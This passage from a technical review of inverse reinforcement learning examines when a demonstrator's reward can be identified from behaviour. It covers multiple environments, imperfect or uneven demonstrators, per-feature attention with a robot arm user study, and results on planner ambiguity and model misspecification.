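| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the last two rows, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse on new dynamics than a copied policy. When the ten environments differed evenly, using several instead of one improved results a lot, and selecting them carefully added little more. Careful selection helped more when the differences were uneven, because going through the environments in turn wastes demonstrations on ones that reveal the same thing.

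The second experiment used sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of unknown worth. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100, but the guarantee does not cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which revealed that she had no preference among the ordinary squares.

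The demonstrators were simulations that followed the assumed policy exactly, and the features covered every state and action, so the reward model could not be missing anything. The experiments show that the choice of environment matters a great deal under these conditions, but not how much of the saving would remain with human demonstrators.

### Assumptions about the reward

When only one environment is available, the learner can shrink the feasible set by making assumptions about the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores until it gets thirsty. The ambiguity is greater here because ν can take any value in every state at every step, and a deadline no longer reduces it. They try two sparsity assumptions, one that the reward changes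 as few times as possible and the other that it combines as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance.

For the first assumption, their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. It extends a stretch of time for as long as an unchanging reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new stretch. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in the reward. In a five-by-five grid with 50 steps and five changes, the algorithm located every change when it had the exact policy. When it had to learn from demonstrations, it needed 8 million trajectories to do the same, and with 200,000 it found only about one change on average.

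For the second assumption, they inferred a reward from the exact policy in an open grid and then used it in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares. They scored each resulting policy by the log-likelihood it gave to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
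| Fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Original policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum entropy with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The sparse reward came close to the best possible score. Maximum entropy again did worse than copying, but it was limited to a constant reward when the true reward changed. The true reward in this test used only two features, one for each of the agent's two goal locations, so the assumption of sparsity was correct. If it had been false, the policy would not have revealed this, because the feasible set always contains rewards that fit perfectly.

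The most common assumption is that the list of features is known. Two sets of weights can then fit the same policy only if their difference amounts to potential shaping in the environment where the demonstrations took place. On the table with two routes, for example, the weights (6, 4) and (2, 1) still fit the same policy because their difference adds the same total to both routes.

Knowing the reward's features can also make the reward identifiable when adding environments cannot. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies regardless of its decisions. Because productivity is an exogenous variable, the reward is not identifiable in general, and the rank for two environments was 552 instead of the required 799. They then told the learner that the reward combines three features: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment.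 The learner then recovered the exact weights of 1, 1 and −1. Not even an additive constant was left undetermined, because no combination of the three features is constant.

All of this assumes that the list of features is complete. In the two-step task, suppose the learner has a single feature, which is 1 for taking L and 0 otherwise. A weight of 1 reproduces the original policy exactly, and the reward is fully identified. But the demonstrator's true reward might be −2 for L and 3 for leaving x. The learner has no feature for leaving x, so after the swap it predicts that she will take L with probability 0.73, when the true probability is 0.007. A robot that acts on the inferred reward takes L and gets −2, when it would have got 3 for R.

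## Demonstrations that are imperfect or uneven

Most identifiability results assume that the demonstrator follows a known behavioural model with a known β. In practice, the learner is not given β. The demonstrations may come from several people of different skill, and one person can be careful about the tilt of the cup but careless about the laptop.

### Equally careless about everything

The simplest imperfect demonstrator is equally noisy about every feature, so a single β describes her noise. As before, her choices reveal only the product βθ. On the first table, weights of 2 and 1 with β = 1 produce the same behaviour as weights of 4 and 2 with β = 0.5.

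Longer tasks do not help. With β included, the soft Bellman equations are

Q = r + γE[V], V = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βQ), π = exp(β(Q − V)).

Multiplying the first two by β and writing Q̃ for βQ and Ṽ for βV gives

Q̃ = βr + γE[Ṽ], Ṽ = ln Σ_a exp(Q̃), π = exp(Q̃ − Ṽ).

The equations for a demonstrator with reward r and carelessness set by β are the same as those for β = 1 and reward βr, so demonstrations in one environment cannot separate β from the scale of the reward. Adding a second environment cannot separate them either if the demonstrator is equally careless in both.

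A robot needs to know the scale of her reward only when it weighs that reward against something in fixed units. Suppose the person-side path uses more electricity, and the designer has set the penalty for this at 2.5 units of reward. If the weights are 2 and 1, the path's advantage is 1.80, which is too small to offset the penalty. If they are 4 and 2, the advantage is 3.60, which is large enough.

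Uniform noise also increases the number of demonstrations needed. At β = 1, the demonstrator takes the person-side path 86% of the time, and about eight demonstrations are enough to put that share two standard errors above 50%. At β = 0.1, the share is 54%, and reaching the same threshold takes about 500 demonstrations.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

Demonstrators make some mistakes because they don't yet know what is good for them. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, use the example of watching a friend play slot machines without seeing the payouts. If the best machine paid badly on her first few tries, she may avoid it all evening. Her choices reveal what she believes about the machines, which may differ from their true average payouts, so Petriconi and colleagues try to recover her beliefs.

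They assume that she plays machine a with probability

q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a),

where μ_a is her current estimate of its average payout and σ_a is her uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate σ_a from the number of times she has played each machine, given her initial uncertainty and the variability of the payouts. Inverting the formula gives μ_a = σ_a v⁻¹(q_a) + κ, and κ cancels when the observer subtracts one machine's estimate from another's.

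For example, suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution and there are two machines with σ = 0.5 each. If she plays them with probabilities of 84% and 16%, she believes that the first pays about 1 more than the second. An error of 0.1 percentage points in these probabilities changes the inferred difference by only 0.004. If she plays the second machine 0.1% of the time, the inferred difference is 3.09, but the same error can reduce it to 2.88. The calculation becomes unstable as she settles on a favourite, so Petriconi and colleagues evaluate it only on rounds in which she was still exploring. A demonstrator who is still practising therefore shows more about how large she believes the difference is than a polished one, who mainly shows which option she prefers.

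### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

When several people provide demonstrations, the standard methods pool them. Suppose two people share the weights 2 and 1, but the first has β = 1 and the second has β = 0.1. The first takes the person-side path in 86% of runs and the second in 54%. A maximum entropy policy fitted to equal numbers of runs from both takes it in 70%, so it does worse than the better demonstrator. More generally, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that a policy that matches the pooled feature expectations earns exactly the demonstrators' average true reward.

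Their method, IRLEED, fits a separate model for each person. Demonstrator i has a precision β_i and a bias b_i, and follows the causal-entropy policy for the reward (θ + b_i)·φ. She can therefore be sloppy, or consistently pursue slightly the wrong thing, or both. The learner estimates the shared weights θ together with every β_i and b_i by maximum likelihood. The gradient for the shared weights is

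Σ_i β_i (μ_i − μ̂_i),

where μ_i stands for the feature expectations in person i's demonstrations and μ̂_i for the model's prediction. Precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on θ. The bias b_i absorbs what is peculiar to one person. The estimate of β_i rises when her demonstrations earn more, under the reward she seems to pursue, than the model predicts.

The scale problem is worse here. Person i's behaviour depends only on β_i(θ + b_i), so the data cannot determine how much of her reward is shared and how much is bias. The likelihood is just as high if θ is zero and each person's bias accounts for all of her behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge this and add a penalty on large biases in the neural-network version.

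If every demonstrator has the same β, a penalty on squared biases sets θ to the average of the individual rewards. Suppose three demonstrators all give the person a weight of 1 and give the laptop weights of 1, 2 and 3. The method then returns 2 for the laptop. If their trainer had taught all three to exaggerate the danger to the laptop, and their weights were 3, 3.5 and 4, the method would return 3.5, because it can't distinguish a bias that everyone shares from a preference.

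In their first experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators in a grid world and drew their biases from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the biases did cancel out on average. Across 121 settings with different amounts of noise and bias, IRLEED's policy performed 30.3% better on average than the policy from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased. In one case, they visited one corner too often, which led the standard method to overestimate how valuable that corner was. IRLEED removed most of that error.

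The other experiments measured only performance. In two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, each method learned from three demonstrators and could practise in the environment. The table gives scores relative to the best demonstrator's. The standard method is inverse soft-Q learning, which IRLEED extends.

| Task | Demonstrators | Average demonstrator | Standard method | IRLEED |
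|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Noisy and biased | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Pole | Biased only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Landing | Noisy and biased | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Landing | Biased only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED also benefited from recordings of people playing two Atari games, although the screenshots had different colours and timing and no method learned much from the recordings alone. Adding them to simulated expert play raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, while the standard method's scores hardly changed. In the robot task Hopper, IRLEED did better than the standard method on a mixture of one good, one mediocre and one very poor run, but both would have done better with the good run alone.

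These results support modelling people separately when the aim is a competent policy. They are weaker evidence about rewards, because Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only in the grid world and give no guarantee that it will be closer to the true reward than the standard method's.

### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

One can avoid estimating β by stating how much reward each demonstrator loses at most. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attach such a declared level ε_k to each demonstrator k. A reward r stays in the feasible set only if, for every k,

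(value of the best policy under r) − (value of demonstrator k's policy under r) ≤ ε_k.

The best policy's value is not a linear function of the reward, so the learner adds an auxiliary list of state values v and requires v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every action. The smallest such list is the optimal value function. All the conditions are then linear in r and v, so standard software can handle them. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, because a loss of 0.1 is only meaningful if the reward has a fixed scale.

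The first table shows how this works if the two weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The true weights, 2 for the laptop and 1 for the person, become 0.667 and 0.333, and the person-side path is better by 0.60. A demonstrator who takes it in 80% of her runs loses 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 on average. The learner is not given this figure and uses the declared level instead. On the second table, the person-side path is better only if the laptop weight is above 0.636.

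| Declared level | Laptop weights that remain feasible | Better path on the second table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (too low) | 0.56 to 0.61 | Laptop side for all of them |
| 0.12 (exact) | 0.55 to 0.67 | Depends on the weight |
| 0.50 (too high) | 0.47 to 0.97 | Depends on the weight |

Overstating the demonstrator's suboptimality leaves the learner undecided. Understating it is worse, because this excludes the true weight, and the same wrong path is optimal under every remaining reward. The calculation doesn't reveal the error, because a constant reward satisfies any declared level of suboptimality, so the feasible set is never empty.

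A poor demonstrator can still be useful. Suppose two demonstrators each have a declared level of 0.50, and the second takes the laptop-side path in 70% of her runs. If the laptop mattered very much, she would lose more than 0.50, so adding her shrinks the feasible range from 0.47–0.97 to 0.47–0.68. Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set of rewards. The set shrinks exactly when some reward in it would make the new demonstrator's loss greater than her declared level.

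They also give two conditions under which the set approaches the rewards that make the optimal policy optimal. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low declared level. The other is that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's constraint excludes it. This requires enough variety in the demonstrators' behavior, but none of them has to be near-optimal. Both results assume that no declared level is too low. The second also needs some levels to be nearly exact, because a loose constraint excludes little. Declaring generous levels therefore keeps the true reward in the set, but the second condition can then no longer be used to recover it.

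Kim and colleagues avoid returning the constant reward by picking the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy known to be bad, such as one that acts at random.

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the previous one, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

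| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most striking. Together, twenty people who each know one shortcut reveal nearly everything, but a learner that fits their average behaviour gets data in which only one person in twenty uses each shortcut. However, every demonstrator, including the optimal one, had the same declared level of 0.1, and the maximum entropy learner used β = 1 for everyone. The experiment therefore did not test whether accurate individual levels help, or measure how much of the gain came from the rule for picking a reward.

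The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer lists one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool name. The feasible-set method achieved this in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy learner averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

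The setup of this comparison favored the new method. The method's baseline was an answer in which every tool name was "unknown", which gave the learner an example of the exact mistake the demonstrators made. The maximum entropy objective did not use this baseline, and it fits the demonstrators' answers, including their mistakes.

When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and lowering them while monitoring performance on held-out data. Monitoring performance requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad, but often the demonstrations were supposed to provide that distinction.

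### Ranked and failed examples

People who cannot say how much reward a demonstration loses may still be able to say which of two is better. T-REX, a 2019 method that Kim and colleagues describe, learns from such rankings. It models the probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i as

exp(r(τ_j)) / [exp(r(τ_i)) + exp(r(τ_j))],

and picks the reward that makes the observed rankings most probable. Suppose three runs differ only in their total distance from the laptop, which is 8, 10 and 12, and the demonstrator ranks them in that order. The learner infers a positive laptop weight, and a robot that acts on it can go for 14 and do better than every demonstration. It could also overshoot, because the ranking contains no evidence about whether she cares about distances beyond 12. D-REX, a 2020 successor, creates rankings without asking anyone, by cloning the demonstrator and assuming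 that the clone gets worse as the algorithm adds noise to it.

Kim and colleagues object that rankings don't help when people are equally good but specialise in different things. They also construct a case with three actions in which T-REX puts all the reward on the second-best action. Two mediocre demonstrators, who mostly take that action, rank above a bad one. The best demonstrator also ranks above the bad one, but no ranking compares her with the mediocre ones. The second-best action therefore has two rankings in its favour and the best action has only one. The flaw is real, but the comparison with the feasible-set method is uneven, because that method is given the fact that the best demonstrator is optimal. One more ranking would have given T-REX similar information.

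Failed demonstrations can also narrow the set of possible reward functions. If every successful run stays well away from the laptop, the learner sees little of what goes wrong close to it, and a run labelled as a failure provides that information. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson developed inverse reinforcement learning from both successes and failures.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use "failure" differently, to mean an example that the learner itself gets wrong. They try to infer the reward that a language model absorbed when its developers trained it to be less toxic. For each prompt, they take one answer from the model before this training and one from the model after it, and treat the later answer as preferred. The reward is a weighted sum θ·h, where h is a fixed language model's numerical representation of the answer.

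During training, the learner flags a pair if the preferred answer's reward is lower than the other's or only slightly higher. If toxicity labels are available, it also flags answers whose reward has the wrong sign. A second set of weights, trained only on the flagged pairs, then corrects the reward. For these pairs, the learner requires a larger difference in reward or a more decisive probability. It starts with clear errors, moves on to subtler ones, and gradually reduces the emphasis on failures to avoid fitting noise.

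Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the feasible reward set. An ordinary pair requires θ·d ≥ 0, where d is the difference between the two answers' representations, and a flagged pair requires θ·d ≥ M for some margin M. Any θ that makes θ·d positive meets the stricter requirement once it is multiplied by a large enough number. Apart from exact ties, the constraints therefore exclude only scales of θ and leave every trade-off available. In practice, a penalty on the size of the correction stops the weights from growing freely, so the margins do influence which reward the learner picks. But the designer chooses the margins rather than observing them in the language model's behaviour.

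Emphasising difficult pairs also carries a risk. Sometimes the later model's answer is the more toxic of the two, and a good reward will score it lower. The algorithm would treat this correct judgment as a failure and try to reverse it. Patel and colleagues nevertheless report that their rewards matched the known training reward better than those of standard methods. Training a new model on these rewards also reduced toxicity more, almost as much as training on the true reward.

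### Careful about the cup, careless about the laptop

All the methods so far give each demonstrator at most one level of care. Merker and colleagues instead give every feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)).

This makes a large difference on the first table. The weights in the next table are always 2 for the laptop and 1 for the person.

| β for the laptop | β for the person | Share of runs on the person side |
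|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 29% |
| 0 | 1 | 3% |

Uniform carelessness brings the share closer to 50% but never below it. If the demonstrator is only half as attentive to the laptop, she takes the other path in most of her runs. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both features could explain this with equal weights, and would conclude that she cares less about the laptop than she does.

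When β is zero for the laptop, the laptop's weight θ_L drops out of the formula. Weights of 0, 2 and 200 all make the demonstrations equally probable, so no amount of this data can recover the weight. A demonstrator who doesn't care about the laptop behaves the same way as one who isn't paying attention to it. Without some assumption about how people choose, no method can distinguish preferences from mistakes. Merker and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by asking for new demonstrations.

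### Finding the neglected feature and asking about it

The robot first has to decide what to ask about. Merker and colleagues expect a feature to vary little between demonstrations if the demonstrator attends to it and a lot if she ignores it. To estimate how much variation to expect in each case, they simulate demonstrators for every possible subset of attended features and record the distribution of each feature's variance when it is attended to and when it is ignored. The robot compares the variance in the real demonstrations with these two distributions. For example, if the observed variance of the distance to the laptop is five times as probable for an ignored feature as for an attended one, and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she ignored it is 5/6.

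The robot does this for whole sets of features at once and picks the most probable set. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. High variance could still mean that the demonstrator does not care about a feature, so the robot tells her which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks her to demonstrate the task again with that in mind.

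For the original demonstrations, the learner then uses a low β for the flagged feature and a high β for the rest, and it does the reverse for the new ones. Suppose the demonstrator ignored the laptop at first, then attended only to it once the robot had asked. With the usual weights of 2 and 1, she takes the person-side path in 3% of the original runs and in more than 99% of the new ones. A learner that accounts for the shift can recover the person's weight from the original set and the laptop's from the new one. A learner that pools equal numbers of both finds the person-side path in 51% of runs and estimates that the two paths are almost equally good, when one is better by 1.80.

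Low variance in a feature doesn't always mean that the demonstrator was controlling it. If the laptop stood at the far edge of the table in every session, its distance from the cup might hardly change, and the robot could mistake this for careful control.

The researchers first tested the method with simulated demonstrators and a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The four features were the distances to the laptop and the person, the height above the table, and the tilt of the cup. Each run began with 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. The researchers scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward.

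When one feature was ignored, asking about the feature the detector flagged worked better than asking about a random one, and nearly matched a robot that knew the right answer. When two were ignored, it still worked better, but the size of the advantage depended on which two. Unusually, for height, learned rewards scored well even before the robot asked about it, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. After the researchers added four irrelevant objects, the method still did at least as well as random questions.

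The simulated demonstrators had β = 0 for whatever they were ignoring, both before and after the question. This nearly matches the pattern the learner's weighting assumes, which real people follow less consistently.

### Twelve people and a real robot

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Merker and colleagues told them to keep the cup upright, low over the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant worked under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried out the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the distance to the person and the distance to the laptop.

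The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured the change in reward, normalised so that the best and worst test trajectories differ by 1. Reward rose by 0.021 with an explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants watched the robot. The advantage of explanations was statistically significant, though the rise was only about 2% of the difference between the best and worst trajectories.

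Most of this advantage came from the weighting, which the researchers applied only to the demonstrations that followed an explanation in the main comparison. Without the weighting, these demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others. When the researchers applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only an explanation gives the robot grounds to assume what a person attended to. This is reasonable, and participants who had watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had neglected. But the study does not establish that explanations produce better demonstrations when the learner treats all demonstrations the same way.

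The explanations changed people's demonstrations. Participants varied more on the features the robot had not named, as expected if they paid less attention to those features, but they also varied more on the named feature. The standard deviation of participants' average distance from the person was 0.022 without guidance and 0.099 with an explanation, although the average distance hardly changed. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop or the person as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. A more specific question, or a picture of the intended behaviour, might have helped.

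The explanations did not noticeably reduce the participants' workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred watching found it easier to correct a concrete movement than to respond to an abstract statement.

In the study, the explanation always named the feature that the initial demonstrations had neglected. The study therefore tested how people respond when the robot names the right feature, but not how often the detector would identify that feature from real people's demonstrations. It also did not test real indifference, because everyone had been told that all four features mattered. A person who does not care about the laptop might still keep the cup away from it out of politeness after the robot mentions it, and the learner would mistake this for a preference. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot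 could first ask whether the feature matters.

The robot can only ask about features on its list. The language model that shortens this list was told to reject any feature whose effect on behaviour was unclear, so it could remove the feature behind an unusual preference before the robot sees any demonstrations. If the list never included height, the demonstrator could carry the cup at a different height every time and the robot would not ask about it.

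## When the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

Every method so far assumes a link between the demonstrator's reward and her behaviour. The Boltzmann model, the causal-entropy model and the model with a separate β for each feature all assume that she favours what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot avoid assuming this link by inferring it from her behaviour along with the reward.

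### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link a planner. It is a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy p(R), so it contains all of a person's skills, habits and biases. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's planner and reward together produce her policy, π = p(R).
2. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy, including pairs with opposite rewards.
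3. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would accept as a fair description of her is more complicated than that.
5. Therefore, neither her behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations will lead a learner to her reward.

The split into planner and reward is a definition, and it is easy to prove that many planner-reward pairs fit the same behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the person-side path on the first table, and her true weights are 2 for the laptop and 1 for the person.

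| Planner | Weights | Her path | Path of a robot that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 2 and 1 | Person side | Person side |
| Picks the lowest reward | −2 and −1 | Person side | Laptop side |
| Ignores the reward | Any | Person side | Depends on the weights |

More data cannot separate these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann already give the learner the exact policy and dynamics, so it can predict everything the demonstrator does. A second table helped when she was known to choose well, but it does not help here, because on every table someone who minimises −R makes the same choices as someone who maximises R.

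A robot cannot rule out large regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has regret of at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. Suppose a robot has to choose between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1. If it takes an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, its regret is 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no policy can reduce it further.

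### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual way out of such results is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then construct three absurd pairs:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the actions in π and 0 for all others;
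- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the actions in π and 0 for all others.

Given a program for any pair that fits, a short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward and outputs π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the absurd pairs. If all of this takes c bits, then

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c.

This includes the simplest pair that fits. If that pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 200, no absurd pair needs more than 1,000,200. Adding two minus signs turns the true pair into one with the opposite reward, so these two pairs also have about the same complexity.

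The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the extra instructions to be short, which seems fair. However, pairs with "about the same complexity" can still have very different probabilities, because simplicity priors typically halve the probability for each extra bit. A difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, but these odds could favour either the true reward or its opposite, depending on the language.

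The claim that a fair description is more complicated is a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a planner has to quantify every such bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a fair description contains judgements that are not in the policy. These points are plausible, but the conclusion does not depend on them. If the true pair were as simple as the absurd ones, a preference for simplicity still could not distinguish it from them.

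### How much does the learner have to assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that it cannot deduce from observations. They compare this to Hume's claim that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

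One reply is that partial knowledge of human planning may be enough. For example, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 and weights of 2 and 1 makes the same choices as one with β = −1 and weights of −2 and −1. Requiring β to be positive rules out the opposite reward, and assumes only that people choose what they want more often than what they don't want. Armstrong and Mindermann would count this as a normative assumption, but they don't object to such assumptions. They see many options between assuming nothing and assuming that people are noisily rational.

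A researcher could also study the planner where the reward is known. She could pay the demonstrator to keep the cup away from the laptop, record the demonstrator's mistakes, and use them to interpret the demonstrator's behaviour at home. This works if the demonstrator adopts the paid goal as her own and makes the same mistakes at home, but the researcher cannot confirm this from the behaviour at home. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

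Asking people what they want raises the same issue, because speaking is an action, and a planner that minimises its reward might give misleading answers. Evidence from brain research falls outside the argument, which considers only the policy and not the process that produces it. But someone would still have to decide which parts of that process count as wanting something and which count as making a mistake. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

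Each of these replies adds an assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour alone, so none of them refutes the argument. But they make it matter less in practice, because hardly anyone doubts that people mostly pursue what they want. It is much harder to say how accurate the rest of the planner has to be.

### A definition of robustness

Assuming the wrong planner can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared a learner that knew how a simulated demonstrator was irrational with one that always assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than differences between the irrationalities did. In one case, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she looked too few steps ahead to see the one at the top. The Boltzmann learner concluded that the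 bottom reward could not be much lower than the top one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define how much error a behavioural model tolerates. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the process that really produces the behaviour. Both turn a reward into a policy. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

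1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. The model f can produce every policy that g can.
4. The two are different.

In the first condition, R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is a reward the learner might infer from the behaviour. The second condition ensures that the learner would do well if its model were right. The third ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model.

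To measure the distance between two rewards, Skalse and Abate first remove everything that doesn't affect how policies rank, such as potential shaping. They then rescale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5, which they consider very large, corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled rewards.

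### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022) used a stricter, yes-or-no standard earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked which errors in the behavioural model still lead to an inferred reward with exactly the same best policies as the true reward, or the same ranking of all policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
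|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Causal entropy | No simple condition | A wrong weight on entropy only |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the reward. The Boltzmann model also tolerates other errors, but only to a degree. Suppose a demonstrator takes the best of three routes on 50% of her trips, takes the second-best on 20%, and misses a turn and ends up on the worst on the other 30%. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 correctly identifies the best route, but it rates the worst route above the second-best by ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. A robot using this reward would therefore take the worst route if the best one closed.

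Given a distance between rewards, the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models are ε-robust to a process g exactly when a demonstrator who follows g always behaves as the model predicts for some reward at most ε from her own. For example, a demonstrator who overestimates every distance to the laptop by 5% acts as if the weight on that distance were 2.1 rather than 2. The learner then infers 2.1, a small error.

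### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2022, Skalse and Abate showed that the learner is guaranteed to find the correct optimal policies only if it has exactly the right discount factor and dynamics. They presumed that small errors in either would have small effects, but two years later they proved that this is not guaranteed. As long as actions make some difference to what happens next, none of the three standard models is ε-robust to a wrong discount factor for any ε below 0.5, however small the error.

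The two-step task shows how this can happen. The demonstrator chooses L, which leads to x, or R, which leads to y, and then leaves. Suppose that L has a reward of −899, leaving x has a reward of 1,000, and everything else has a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of L is −899 + 900 = 1, so she takes it with probability 0.73.

A learner that accounts for the payment but assumes γ = 0.91 values it at 910. To explain the same behaviour, it infers a reward of −909 for taking L. A robot with this reward and the correct discount factor values L at −909 + 900 = −9, so it picks R. This loses only 1, but that is the entire difference between the two actions. If the robot also planned with γ = 0.91, it would pick L. The theorem still covers that case, because other rewards would then lead to the wrong choice.

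The same holds when the learner assumes the wrong dynamics. Suppose a fair coin pays +1,000 or −1,000, but the learner assumes a 51% chance of winning and so values the gamble at 20. If the demonstrator gambles half the time, the learner infers that the safe action is also worth 20, when it is worth 0.

### Nearly identical policies

Small errors in the policy also cause problems, and a learner always makes some when it estimates the policy from finite data. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to small changes in the policy if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce noticeably different policies. The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models do not meet this condition, and neither does any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward.

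For example, with β = 1, a demonstrator who prefers one path by 0.02 takes it 50.5% of the time, while one who prefers the other path by 0.02 takes the first path 49.5% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance between their rewards is 1, but about 40,000 runs are needed for a share of 50.5% to be two standard errors above 50%.

Confusing these two demonstrators would reduce the reward by only 0.02, but the distance does not reflect how small this loss is because it rescales the rewards. However, an almost even split between the paths does not prove that their rewards are close, because a very careless demonstrator can split her choices this way even when one path is much better.

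### A worst case and a more hopeful bound

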